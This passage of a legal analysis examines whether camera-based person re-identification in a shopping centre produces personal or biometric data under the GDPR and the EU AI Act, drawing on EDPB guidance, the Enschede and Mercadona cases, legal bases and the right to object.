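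Developers of tracking systems sometimes call their data anonymous, as Voihanski and colleagues do. A common argument is that the system stores no names or faces. This argument fails under the EDPB's definition, and under the narrower reading it works only if the operator has no other way to link the data to a name.

Software can use a vector to find the same visitor in another camera's footage, even where nobody can turn the vector back into a picture. This weakens the argument that vectors are not personal data because they cannot be turned back into pictures.

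A vendor whose software barely matches people, such as a lost-property search with Nguyen and colleagues' two safeguards, would have a stronger case that its tracking records are not personal data. An operator could reasonably ask the vendor to support that claim with test results from the operator's own building. Any stored video would still be personal data.

Tracking data can be personal data even if they exist for only a few seconds, though some vendors argue otherwise. The GDPR's definition of processing includes collecting and erasing data and sets no minimum duration. The EDPB's example of the person with the dog also involves live pictures and does not mention a recording. A vector that exists for 30 seconds is therefore personal data for those 30 seconds if the operator can use it to distinguish one visitor from others.

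A short storage time can also make matching more accurate. If the shopping centre deleted each vector after 30 seconds, the gallery would hold about 56 vectors at any moment. With one false match per 10,000 strangers, about one search in 180 would return a wrong match, whereas every search of a full day's gallery returns eight.

Rapid deletion reduces the risk to visitors. A thief who breaks in at night finds no tracking records, and a guard cannot look up last week's visitors. If only hourly totals remain, those totals may be anonymous. Rapid deletion therefore helps an operator show that its processing is proportionate, but the operator still needs a legal basis and must inform visitors.

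### Wi-Fi tracking in Enschede

A Dutch case shows how hard it can be for a regulator to prove that data can identify people. According to Gemeente.nu's *Raad van State* (2026), the city of Enschede used sensors in its centre from 25 May 2018 to pick up the MAC addresses of phones with Wi-Fi switched on. A MAC address is a number that identifies a device on a network. The system hashed and shortened each address into a code that did not show the original number, and the city used the codes to count visitors.

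The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the city €600,000 for processing the phone users' personal data without a legal basis (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2021). According to Wray (2021), the regulator accepted that the city had not meant to track anyone and found no evidence that it had, but considered it a serious violation to use a system that made tracking possible. A spokesperson replied that the city only counted people and did not follow them.

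The codes were pseudonymous, but the tracking was not clearly short-lived. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that excessive storage was one of the faults behind the fine. The case therefore does not test the argument about data that exist for only seconds.

The regulator argued that an employee of the sensor vendor could identify a phone's owner by sight. According to the decision, which Zwenne quotes, the vendor knew exactly where each sensor was and could read its working memory. When a sensor detected a new phone, someone at the site or watching a camera could see who had just walked into range, especially at quiet times, and could ask that person for their phone's MAC address to confirm the match.

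The Overijssel district court annulled the fine on 2 February 2024. It found that the regulator had repeatedly relied on what seemed plausible instead of investigating the facts. The court said the regulator should have examined whether anyone was reasonably likely to identify people in this way, given the cost, time and technology involved. According to BarentsKrans' *Data & Privacy Update* (2024), the court ruled that a theoretical possibility was not sufficient evidence.

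The sensor vendor, PFM Intelligence Group, said the court had concluded that the anonymised addresses were not personal data, and Computable reported the ruling in similar terms. The passages that Zwenne quotes support the narrower conclusion that the regulator had not proved the data were personal.

The regulator appealed to the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such cases, arguing instead that the city had already identified people directly because it could use the MAC addresses and locations to count unique visitors. This is close to the EDPB's definition. On 29 July 2026 the Council refused to consider this argument. According to Rechtspraak's *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (2026), the judges saw no reason why the regulator could not have made and proved the point in its original decision, and an authority cannot normally wait until a court case to explain why conduct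 deserves a fine. The regulator had not otherwise challenged the substance of the district court's ruling, so the annulment stands.

Gemeente.nu reported that the Council of State agreed with the district court. The Council did reach the same outcome, but it did not decide whether counting unique visitors identifies them. A regulator could still argue in a new case that it does, if it raises the argument from the start and supports it with evidence.

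A camera operator should not expect the same result as Enschede. The Wi-Fi sensors there recorded codes, not pictures, so to argue that people could be identified, the regulator had to imagine an employee standing in the street at a quiet hour. A camera system computes each vector from a picture of the person, and the operator often keeps the video as well. If so, a regulator could demonstrate identification by asking a guard to open the recording at the time and place given in a track.

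### The proposal to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

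The part about later recipients would have differed most from the EDPB's position. A vendor that copied vectors for training could have treated them as anonymous even if it expected to pass them to a company that could identify people from them. The shopping centre would have gained much less, because it has its own means of identifying visitors.

The Council of the EU removed the change from its draft in February 2026 and left it out of the position it agreed in October. The change could still return during the negotiations with the European Parliament.

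## Deciding whether the features are biometric data

Article 9 bans using biometric data to identify people. The usual exception for private camera operators is explicit consent, which the shopping centre can't realistically collect from 10,000 visitors a day. If its vectors fall under Article 9, the centre probably has to redesign its tracking or stop it. Otherwise, it may be able to rely on legitimate interests.

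### The definition and the prohibition

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. It gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples.

The GDPR doesn't define "specific technical processing". Jasserand (2016), in *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*, interprets it using the steps of biometric recognition. A system captures an image of the trait, called a sample. It extracts the features that best tell people apart and stores them as a template. Later it compares a new sample with the template. In tracking software, the cropped image is the sample, the feature vector is the template, and the gallery search is the comparison. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Biometric Modalities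 and their Use*, think that technical processing in the legal sense starts only when the system extracts features. The vector meets this part of the definition on either reading.

The requirement of a physical or behavioural characteristic is harder to apply to some designs. A face or a fingerprint is physical, while gait, voice and signature are behavioural. Build is also physical on any ordinary reading, but a coat is not a physical characteristic because it isn't part of the body.

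Most of the argument is about unique identification. Data about an identifiable person are already personal data, but Jasserand argues that biometric data must relate to someone who is actually identified. Unique identification can't require certainty, though. Jasserand points out that nobody has shown scientifically that no two people share a fingerprint, and that every biometric comparison yields a probability. The definition lists fingerprints as an example, so a method that sometimes errs can still qualify.

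Article 9(1) adds a further condition, covering biometric data only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. *A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union* (Kindt, 2023) traces how the text became this narrow. The European Commission's 2012 proposal did not require technical processing and left biometric data off the list of sensitive data. The European Parliament put them on the list in 2014. The Council added the technical processing requirement later that year, and the purpose condition was added in the final negotiations in 2016. As a result, Kindt writes, special protection depends on how the data are used rather than on how sensitive they are.

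Lawyers disagree about whether Article 9 covers verification, in which a system checks a claimed identity against one stored template. Jasserand thinks it does, while Bisztray and colleagues cite Bygrave and Tosoni, who think it doesn't. The operator of a tracking system can't rely on this doubt, because the system compares each new vector with thousands of others.

### Why ordinary video falls outside

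Under recital 51 of the GDPR, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by specific technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. The EDPB applies the same reasoning to video. The shopping centre's footage and cropped images are therefore personal data but not biometric data in themselves.

The centre could therefore keep a month of cropped images under the ordinary rules and compute face templates from them later, and the stricter rules would apply only from that moment. Kindt objects that companies and governments can build up large collections of pictures this way and that police may search them afterwards without telling anyone. She sees a conflict with the European Court of Human Rights, which took facial recognition into account in *Gaughran v. The United Kingdom* (2020) when it held that keeping a man's photograph, fingerprints and DNA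 profile interfered with his private life.

Kindt proposes a definition that would cover distinctive characteristics "used or fit for use by automated means" to identify or verify living people. Under that definition, a sharp cropped image would probably be biometric data from the moment the camera saved it. Current law has no such rule, so the saved image does not count as biometric data.

### Where the EDPB draws the line

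The EDPB's main statement on cameras and biometrics is section 5 of its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*, adopted in final form on 29 January 2020. Paragraph 76 turns the two GDPR provisions into three criteria: the nature of the data, the means of processing and the purpose.

According to paragraph 80, Article 9 does not apply when a controller wants to distinguish one category of people from another without uniquely identifying anyone. In its example, a shop owner shows customers adverts based on their apparent age and gender. Article 9 does not apply if the system only detects those traits, creates no templates for identifying people, and processes no other special category data.

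Paragraph 82 almost describes the shopping centre. If a controller stores biometric data, usually as templates, to notice when someone re-enters an area or enters another one, the EDPB considers that the purpose is to identify that person uniquely, so Article 9 applies from the start. The example is a shop that doesn't know its customers' names but recognises them at several billboards and continues its tailored advertising from one to the next. The EDPB calls this biometric identification because the system uses "physical characteristics" to detect specific people coming back and to track them, "like the visitors of a shopping mall".

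Under the two paragraphs together, a tracking system that also estimates age and gender is unlikely to qualify for the shop owner's exemption. The exemption depends on storing no vector for matching, and software such as Intel's stores one alongside its age and gender estimates.

It is less certain that paragraph 82 covers vectors built from clothing and body shape. The Board was writing about stored "biometric data", so it assumed that the data already meet the definition. The only example of a template is a set of facial measurements, and the surrounding examples concern face recognition. However, the Board's stated reason refers to physical characteristics in general, so it applies to a system that tracks people by their build but not to one that tracks them by coat colour.

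Real vectors contain information about both build and clothing, and the guidelines have no rule for such mixtures. On the more cautious reading, a system uses physical characteristics if build contributes noticeably to the match, which would bring the centre's 512 numbers within the definition of biometric data. The centre could argue that build contributes negligibly, but it would need evidence.

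The EDPB also rejects the argument that Article 9 does not cover templates that exist only briefly. In its view, a shop acts unlawfully if its face recognition system captures passers-by who have not agreed to it, even if the shop deletes their templates as quickly as possible. Likewise, a hotel that wants an alert when a VIP arrives needs the consent of every guest the cameras scan, because the software has to examine all of them to find the VIP. A guard who searches the gallery for one shoplifter also has the software compare that person with everyone else.

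### Matching without knowing who someone is

Two trade associations objected to this position in September 2019, when the guidelines were still a draft. Bitkom (2019), which represents the German digital industry, argued that matching two templates uniquely identifies a person only if the controller has linked the older template to other information that establishes exactly who the person is. Its examples were shops that use templates to avoid counting the same customer twice or to measure how long people queue, and have no interest in who the customers are. DIGITALEUROPE made nearly the same argument, with the same examples, in its *Response to EDPB consultation on video devices* (2019). The Board kept the re-entry passage in the final version.

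The associations have a point about the wording. If identifying someone uniquely meant only telling them apart from others, "uniquely" would add little to the ordinary test for personal data. Jasserand's higher threshold supports them on this point.

By her account, however, biometric specialists use "identification" to mean establishing that a sample and an earlier template come from the same person, without needing to know that person's civil identity. Joining tracklets across cameras does this. It is also hard to see why Article 9 should depend on whether the operator knows a person's name, since an operator that recognises the same unnamed visitor every week for a year knows more about that visitor than one that once reads a name off a loyalty card.

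Jasserand writes that a person is identified only if their characteristics match data recorded earlier, and that after a failed match they remain unidentified. If the centre's software worked perfectly, 10,000 of the day's 80,000 tracklets would match nothing because each would be a visitor's first. Applied strictly, her view would make the first vector of each visit ordinary personal data until the second one arrived. The EDPB avoids this result by looking at the controller's purpose in storing the vectors, which is the same for all 80,000. That fits Article 9(1) better, because the prohibition depends on the purpose of the processing.

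Avoiding double-counting remains the associations' best example. If the centre's counter deleted each vector after 15 minutes and kept only a total, the intrusion would be small. But the counter works by detecting that a particular person has come back, and paragraph 82 contains no exception for counting. An operator that relies on Bitkom's argument risks a court agreeing with the Board.

### Whether build and clothing are distinctive enough

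Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion as the trade associations with a different argument. They discuss police searches, so they apply the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which has the same definition of biometric data as the GDPR. According to the commentary they rely on, biometric traits are stable for long periods of a person's life and distinctive, if not unique. Matching software mostly works on low-resolution pictures that don't capture such traits. It relies instead on what specialists call soft biometrics, such as hair colour, body shape, scars and clothes, and often nobody can tell which of these produced a given match.

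They conclude that person re-identification is unlikely to count as biometric identification, partly for a practical reason. If any combination of clothes, accessories and body shapes counted as biometric data, every AI search for a person's picture would become biometric, and the line between biometric and ordinary personal data would blur. They concede that the features in combination allow a "concerning" degree of identification, and that a search starting from a suspect's photograph follows the same procedure as a biometric system.

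Before the GDPR existed, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU data protection authorities that preceded the EDPB, discussed soft biometrics in its *Opinion 3/2012* on developments in biometric technologies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it took the view that such traits are not biometric in themselves because none of them identifies a person uniquely. That view applies to individual traits. Neither it nor the EDPB's example about age and gender covers a vector that combines dozens of traits, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.

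The GDPR does not distinguish between hard and soft biometrics, and specialists use the terms inconsistently. Bisztray and colleagues quote a definition of soft biometrics that includes material accessories. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses "soft" for traits that can change with time or circumstances, including gait. But the ICO's *Biometrics* (2022) lists gait recognition used for identification as biometric data under the UK GDPR, which defines the term the same way as the EU version. A trait that age or injury can alter may therefore still be biometric data. That weakens the stability argument for body shape, which changes slowly in most adults, but the argument remains strong for clothes, which change every day.

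How distinctive a visitor's features are depends on how many other people the visitor is compared with. At the error rate assumed earlier, a search of one day's gallery returns about as many wrong tracklets as right ones, which hardly anyone would call unique identification. A search of only the neighbouring cameras over the last five minutes compares the visitor with perhaps a few hundred vectors, and the match is nearly always right. The law doesn't state which search counts, but a regulator could reasonably judge the centre by the short one, since the centre designs its tracking around it.

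Other writers accept that soft traits fall outside the definition but regard this as a defect in the law. Bisztray and colleagues argue that the condition of uniqueness excludes soft biometrics and that the condition of purpose excludes classification, even when a system analyses people's bodies closely. In one of their examples, the controller already identifies a person by username while software classifies the person's bodily traits. The username is not biometric, and the bodily analysis is not meant to identify the person, so Article 9's rules on biometric data do not apply. The equivalent in the shopping centre would be a customer who uses a loyalty card at the till while a camera estimates their weight. Article 9 could still apply if the estimate amounted to health data.

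A vendor's description is not a reliable basis for deciding whether features are biometric data. FootfallCam describes the same technique differently in two undated posts. In one, it writes that its software uses each person's "unique biometric characteristics, such as body shape, size, clothing color, and hairstyle". The other, *Re-ID Technology in Retail Analytics*, lists clothing colour, body shape and movement patterns as "non-biometric attributes" and adds that the company collects no biometric or personal data. Taken literally, the first description meets most of the definition in Article 4(14), and "movement patterns" in the second sounds like a behavioural characteristic. An operator should ask which features the network uses and classify the system from the answer.

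### Four designs

The table classifies four designs on the assumption that the operator uses each of them to follow individual visitors from camera to camera.

| Design | Bodily or behavioural trait? | Identifies uniquely? | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face templates | Yes, physical | Yes | Applies. Trade associations object only where the operator has no identity linked to the template |
| Gait | Yes, behavioural | Often, given a good recording | Very probably applies |
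| Body-shape vectors | Yes, physical | Disputed | Applies on the EDPB's reasoning, but not on that of Nguyen and colleagues |
| Clothing-only vectors | No | Only for as long as the outfit lasts | Probably does not apply |

A general-purpose appearance vector, such as the centre's, belongs in the third row. Very few products belong in the last row, because a network that receives a picture of a whole person is likely to use the body as well as the clothes.

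A vendor can test the claim that its vectors describe only clothing by filming volunteers before and after they change into completely different outfits. If the software still matches them better than chance, it is using something other than clothes. The vendor can also film volunteers of different builds in identical uniforms, whom a clothing-only system should confuse. Methods designed to match people across changes of outfit, such as the one by Nir and colleagues, fail the first test.

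Cropping the picture to the upper clothing before computing the vector would move a system towards the last row, though the cut of a jacket still shows some of the wearer's shape. The system would match people less accurately, and its vectors would still be personal data.

### Tracks that reveal health or religion

A track can contain special category data even if it involves no biometric data. Suppose a camera in the shopping centre faces the door of a clinic. Track 48,213 disappears at the door at 10:02 and reappears at 10:40. If the centre can connect the track to a person, it has a strong hint about that person's health. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about people whom cameras repeatedly detect entering religious or political buildings.

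According to the EDPB, footage of someone in a wheelchair or wearing glasses is not special category data in itself. Neither is footage from a camera that covers a church, though the operator then has to weigh the visitors' interests especially carefully. Article 9 applies if someone processes the footage to deduce sensitive information. The EDPB's examples include a hospital that monitors a patient's condition by camera and an employer that uses recordings of a demonstration to identify strikers.

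Both trade associations wanted the Board to state that a merely possible deduction is not enough. The Court of Justice has since taken a stricter line. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), a case about Facebook collecting data on visits to other websites, it held that the prohibition applies when the data reveal a special category, even if the controller doesn't want that information or the information is wrong. The prohibition would therefore also cover data showing that a plumber spent 38 minutes in the clinic. The Court added that if a controller collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, the prohibition extends to the whole set.

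Camera footage differs from browsing history, and no court has applied the judgment to tracks in a building. But the centre can easily avoid the question of whether it applies, either by leaving the cameras at the clinic and the prayer room out of the matching or by recording only that a visitor was on the second floor.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies alongside the GDPR and regulates AI systems according to risk. Lawne, in *Biometrics in the EU*, writes that the Act covers four types of biometric technology and classifies them from prohibited to limited risk, depending on their purpose and context.

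The AI Act's definition of biometric data, in Article 3(34), uses the GDPR's wording on technical processing and on physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, but omits the requirement of unique identification. Body measurements used only to sort people into groups can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The difference is somewhat less clear because, under Recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition. Clothing is not a characteristic of the body under either law.

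The Act mainly binds providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. The tracking vendor is a provider and the shopping centre is a deployer. The centre could also take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on the system or substantially modified it.

*Remote biometric identification* means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Act bans it only when used in real time for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with narrow exceptions. A shopping centre counts as publicly accessible even if it is privately owned, but the ban does not apply to a centre that uses the software for its own business. The centre's system could still be high-risk, because Annex III lists remote biometric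 identification without limiting it to the police. The provider must then manage risks, document the system and have it assessed before sale. The deployer must assign trained people to oversee it, and generally may not act on an identification until two people have separately confirmed it.

It is uncertain whether matching tracklets counts as remote identification. Article 3(35) describes biometric identification as recognition for the purpose of "establishing the identity" of a person by comparing their data with a database. Bitkom's argument about unnamed visitors fits that wording better than it fits the GDPR's. A gallery that is emptied every night also looks less like a reference database than a stored list of banned shoplifters does. If the centre added such a list and compared every visitor's face with it, the system would clearly perform remote biometric identification.

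*Biometric categorisation* means assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI systems that do this to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies to both shops and public bodies, with some exceptions for labelling datasets and for law enforcement. Annex III of the Act classes other categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes as high-risk. This may include age and gender, which EU equality law protects, although recital 54 links the entry to the attributes in Article 9 of the GDPR, which include neither. The shop owner whose advertising screen falls outside Article 9 may therefore still have a high-risk system. Whether or not the system is high-risk, the owner must tell customers that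 it is operating.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law separate from the proposal to change the GDPR. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including the biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws, such as machinery and medical devices. A shopping centre that buys a tracking system now can expect the high-risk duties to start during the system's working life. The postponement does not affect the bans or the GDPR.

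## Choosing a legal basis: consent, legitimate interests and the right to object

A private camera operator can realistically use only two of the six legal bases in Article 6, consent and legitimate interests. A public body, such as a city or a state hospital, can't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks and normally uses the public task basis instead. An operator whose system falls under Article 9 also needs one of that article's exceptions, which don't include legitimate interests. The shopping centre therefore has to determine whether its vectors fall under Article 9 before it can choose a basis.

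### Consent when cameras film everyone

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The controller must be able to prove it, and the person must be able to withdraw it at any time. The EDPB thinks that systematic camera monitoring can meet these conditions only in exceptional cases, because cameras film an unknown number of people at once. Walking past a warning sign doesn't normally count as consent.

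Suppose the shopping centre asked every visitor for consent at the door and 99 out of 100 agreed. A hundred people a day would refuse, and the cameras would still record about 800 tracklets of them. If a visitor agreed at the door and withdrew consent at the food court, the centre would have to find and delete her vectors, stop making new ones, and be able to prove it had done so.

When a face recognition system scans everyone, the consent of the few people it is looking for is not enough. In the EDPB's hotel example, the VIPs have agreed to face recognition, but the software also scans every other guest to find them. A hotel that can't get everyone's consent must not use the system in a way that captures the other guests' biometric data, according to the EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a short summary of the Board's guidelines.

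### Where explicit consent can work

Consent becomes workable when the cameras capture only people who have agreed. The EDPB describes a concert hall with two clearly separated entrances, one with face recognition and one where staff scan tickets. The operator has to place the cameras so that they can't capture people in the ticket queue. In another example, face recognition opens a building's door only after the person pushes a button, and anyone can use a badge or key instead.

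The alternative must involve no extra cost or restrictions, and it must serve people whom the device can't read, for example because of a disability. The system must delete the template it made for the comparison as soon as it has a result. The EDPB prefers that the enrolled template stay on the person's own phone or card. If the operator needs a central database, it should encrypt the template with a key that only the person holds.

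The duty to offer an alternative has a narrow exception. A museum may run an exhibition that demonstrates face recognition, and visitors who don't want to take part can skip it. DIGITALEUROPE wanted similar treatment for "frictionless" stores, where cameras replace the till and the service can't exist without them. This reasoning might cover a cashierless shop inside the centre if the shop has its own gate and its cameras don't film the corridor. It doesn't cover the centre's 40 cameras, because visitors who agree and visitors who refuse walk down the same corridors.

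### Employees

According to the EDPB, employers should not rely on consent in most cases, because employees depend on them and may not feel free to refuse. Pressure from colleagues can have the same effect. The Board gives the example of a sports club that films a whole team to analyse its technique, where a player may agree only to avoid letting the others down. Under Article 88 of the GDPR, national law or a collective agreement can set specific rules for staff data.

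In February 2024 the UK regulator, the ICO, ordered Serco Leisure and several related organisations to stop using face recognition and fingerprint scanners to record staff attendance. The systems covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. Serco Leisure had not relied on consent, but the ICO still counted the imbalance of power between employer and staff against it, because staff had no clear way to opt out. The ICO found that the company had not shown why it needed biometric data when ID cards or fobs could record working hours. It did not fine the company but ordered it to destroy the biometric data it had no legal duty to keep.

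The shopping centre's tracking system records cleaners, guards and shop assistants all day, several days a week, so it collects far more about each of them than about any visitor. The EDPB assumes that employees generally don't expect their employer to monitor them. DIGITALEUROPE replied in 2019 that warehouse and factory workers now do expect cameras, if their employer has told them clearly. That may be true of a camera over a loading bay, but the argument is much weaker for a system that can work out how long a cleaner spent in the staff room.

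The centre could keep staff out of the visitor figures without recognising them, by estimating from the rota how often they pass the doors and subtracting that number.

### The legitimate interests test

A controller can rely on legitimate interests only if it or a third party pursues a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people filmed do not outweigh it.

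The Court of Justice (CJEU) applied these conditions to building cameras in *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (C-708/18, 2019). The co-owners of a block of flats in Romania voted in April 2016 to install three cameras, one facing the front of the building, one in the ground-floor hallway and one in the lift. Vandals had repeatedly damaged the lift, and thieves had broken into several flats. An entry system with an intercom and magnetic cards had not stopped them. One resident, TK, had not agreed to the cameras and asked a Bucharest court to order their removal.

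The Romanian court asked whether EU law allows national rules that permit such cameras without the consent of the people filmed. The Court of Justice said it does if the system meets all three conditions, and left the Romanian court to check whether this one did. The Court was interpreting the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the wording of the test is nearly the same in both.

To rely on legitimate interests, an operator must have an interest that is "present and effective" at the time of processing, not hypothetical, according to the CJEU. The court added that an owner need not have already suffered damage. Three months before that judgment, DIGITALEUROPE had objected to the EDPB's draft guidelines, which required a "real-life situation of distress" before a shop could install cameras. It argued that every owner has a direct interest in protecting property, whether or not a crime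 has occurred or is likely. The final guidelines kept the phrase but accept evidence of vandalism at neighbouring shops. National crime statistics alone are not enough. The EDPB also says the danger may be evident at places such as banks, jewellers and petrol stations. It advises operators to record the date, manner and cost of each incident, and to review periodically whether the interest still exists.

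To assess necessity, the CJEU asked whether means less intrusive on people's rights could reasonably achieve the aim as effectively. In the block of flats, the entry system had failed, which suggested that they could not. The controller must also limit how the cameras are used, for example by considering whether running them only at night would be enough and by obscuring areas that don't need watching. DIGITALEUROPE had argued for a looser standard, under which processing is necessary if it makes the pursuit of the aim more effective. That standard is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which allows exceptions to data protection only where they are "strictly necessary".

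The judges listed several factors to weigh against the importance of the interest, which in that case was the safety of all the co-owners. These include how sensitive the data are, how the system processes them, how many people have access, and whether the people filmed could reasonably expect the processing. The EDPB adds the size of the area and the number of people filmed, and contrasts a remote radio mast with a shopping mall. It also thinks people can expect not to be monitored where they sit, eat or relax, which covers the centre's food court. A sign at the entrance doesn't change what visitors can reasonably expect.

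### Counting unique visitors

A commercial interest can be legitimate, and the centre clearly has one in knowing how many people visit, since tenants' rents may depend on visitor numbers. It is harder to show that tracking people is necessary, because an ordinary door counter gives nearly the same figure, with errors mainly from counting people again when they step out and come back.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily visitors leave and return once, so the door counter reports 10,500. A system that compares each arrival with everyone who left in the previous 15 minutes needs a gallery of only about 210 vectors. With one false match per 10,000 comparisons, about one arrival in 48 would still match a stranger. The software would wrongly remove roughly 200 visitors a day from the total while correcting an excess of 500. The centre could instead have someone watch the doors on a few sample days,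 estimate the share of people who return, and apply that percentage to the counter's figures. That may be accurate enough for a monthly report to tenants, in which case storing vectors isn't necessary.

If the centre can show that sampling doesn't work, a narrow design has a fair chance of meeting Article 6. This design would use only the cameras at the doors, delete each vector after 15 minutes and keep hourly totals. Counting with all 40 cameras and an all-day gallery would probably fail, because most of that data wouldn't improve the count. If the EDPB is right that recognising returning visitors is biometric identification, even the narrow design would need an Article 9 exception.

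### Finding a shoplifter

Preventing theft is a stronger interest, and the tenants can share it with the centre. Incident records from the shops would show that the interest is present and effective. Necessity is again the weak point, because guards know which shop a suspect left and when, so they can often follow the suspect manually by checking video from the neighbouring cameras.

Where that takes too long, the centre could store only video and compute vectors after a shop reports a theft. On most days the software would not need to run. A search of the relevant hour would cover about 6,700 tracklets, compared with 80,000 for the whole day, and would return on average less than one wrong match instead of eight. This matters for the balance too, since each wrong match could lead a guard to stop an innocent visitor. Limiting access to a few named guards and logging each search would further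 reduce the intrusion.

The centre has to assess counting and theft separately and document the purpose of each camera. The EDPB considers "safety" or "for your safety" too vague a purpose. Guards can't automatically use vectors stored to count visitors. Searching them for suspects is a new purpose, and the centre would have to show that it is compatible with the original one or find another legal basis.

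A watch list that runs all day is much harder to defend. In July 2021 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €3.15 million, reduced to €2.52 million for early payment. Mercadona had tested face recognition in some of its shops to detect people whom a court had banned from them. The software processed the face of everyone who came in, including children and staff, although it discarded the data of anyone not on the list within a fraction of a second.

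Mercadona relied on the Article 9 exception for legal claims. The AEPD found that a court order against one person did not justify scanning everyone else. It also found failures in data minimisation, notice and the impact assessment. If the centre's vectors are biometric data, this reasoning is a serious obstacle to continuous matching of all visitors. After a reported theft, a single search of one hour of data is easier to connect to a legal claim, but it would still process data about hundreds of people unconnected to the theft.

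### The right to object

People filmed on the basis of legitimate interests or a public task can object under Article 21, for reasons specific to their situation. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If the purpose is direct marketing, such as advertising screens that respond to a visitor, people can object without giving a reason and the controller must always stop.

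According to the EDPB, an operator without compelling grounds can lawfully monitor people only if it can immediately stop the camera from processing a person's data on request, or can make sure that everyone approves before entering. The second option is not available for areas that people are entitled to access as citizens. People can object when entering, while inside or after leaving. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company refuses a visitor's objection because it needs the footage for a current investigation into people entering without permission.

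DIGITALEUROPE warned that shoplifters or their accomplices could ask staff to stop the cameras and then steal, and argued that protecting property, staff and customers should therefore always count as a compelling ground. This is a good reason to refuse an objection to ordinary security video in a shop with a theft problem, but it doesn't apply to counting visitors or analysing their routes, because being left out of those statistics doesn't make theft easier.

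France's data protection authority, the CNIL, argues in *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique*, a legal summary about cameras with automatic image analysis, that people must be able to object at any time and that this right must work in practice. It says most of these systems either capture everyone in view and can't exclude a person who has objected, or would fail their purpose if people could opt out. An operator that can't offer an effective and acceptable way to object therefore needs a legal text that removes the right. Under Article 23 of the GDPR, that text must justify the processing and its proportionality and add safeguards.

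To skip an objector, the shopping centre's software would have to recognise her, so it would have to compute a vector for every visitor and compare it with a stored vector of hers. A vector of her body would be of little use once she changed her clothes. A reliable list of objectors would therefore need their faces, and checking it would mean scanning every visitor's face. The centre could instead offer a route that the matching software doesn't cover, but this would only work if the route led to the shops people want to visit.

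The CNIL's legal claim is more open to dispute. Article 21 lets a controller refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds, so an operator with strong grounds might argue that it can refuse every objection without a special law. But Article 21 requires an answer to each person's particular situation. An operator that decides in advance to refuse everyone in effect abolishes the right, and Article 23 allows that only through legislation. The CNIL's guidance doesn't bind courts, but a French operator has to take it into account.

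The CNIL's summary covers streets and certain places open to the public. It does not cover biometric recognition, which falls under the stricter rules of Article 9. Some local authorities can adopt the necessary text themselves for matters within their powers, but a private shopping centre can't. Police uses need an act of parliament, so a town may not, for example, run software on its street cameras to catch people dumping rubbish unless a law allows it. *CNIL's position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, a commentary on the authority's opinion of July 2022, reports that the CNIL also wants smart cameras used as little as possible.

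### The French exception for statistics

French law allows operators to remove the right to object for processing that produces only statistics. The CNIL sets two conditions. First, the output must be only aggregated, anonymous figures, and any later decision must rest on those figures and not on data about the people filmed. Second, the processing must have no directly operational purpose. It may calculate, display or publish figures, which may inform later decisions, but its purpose may not be to make an immediate decision. The system must not keep the images.

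Even then, the operator needs a legal ground for removing the right to object. If the statistics serve a task in the public interest, Article 21(6) of the GDPR provides one. Otherwise, a 2019 French decree allows the right to be removed only if objections would make the purpose impossible to achieve or seriously obstruct it. In practice, this means that objections would make the results unreliable, that the operator has no effective way to honour them, or that honouring them would be more intrusive than the processing itself, as with keeping a list of objectors' faces.

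The CNIL gives the example of a metro operator that uses cameras to estimate how crowded each train is, so that screens can direct passengers to the emptier ones. Passengers act on this information immediately, but the CNIL considers the purpose informative rather than directly operational.

A shopping centre could probably use the exception for hourly visitor totals that it discusses with tenants at the end of the quarter. An alert that sends a guard to a crowded corridor would fall outside the exception, even if it contained only a number, because its purpose is an immediate response. Counting unique visitors is the hardest case because the software has to single people out, even though the published total may be anonymous. If the vectors are biometric data, the summary doesn't cover the system.

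### Age checks in tobacco shops

A French dispute about tobacco shops shows how the CNIL applies the necessity test to a camera that stores nothing. Some shops had installed cameras that scan a customer's face, estimate their age and show a green or red light. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the suppliers said the devices complied with the GDPR because they neither recorded the images nor sent them to external servers.

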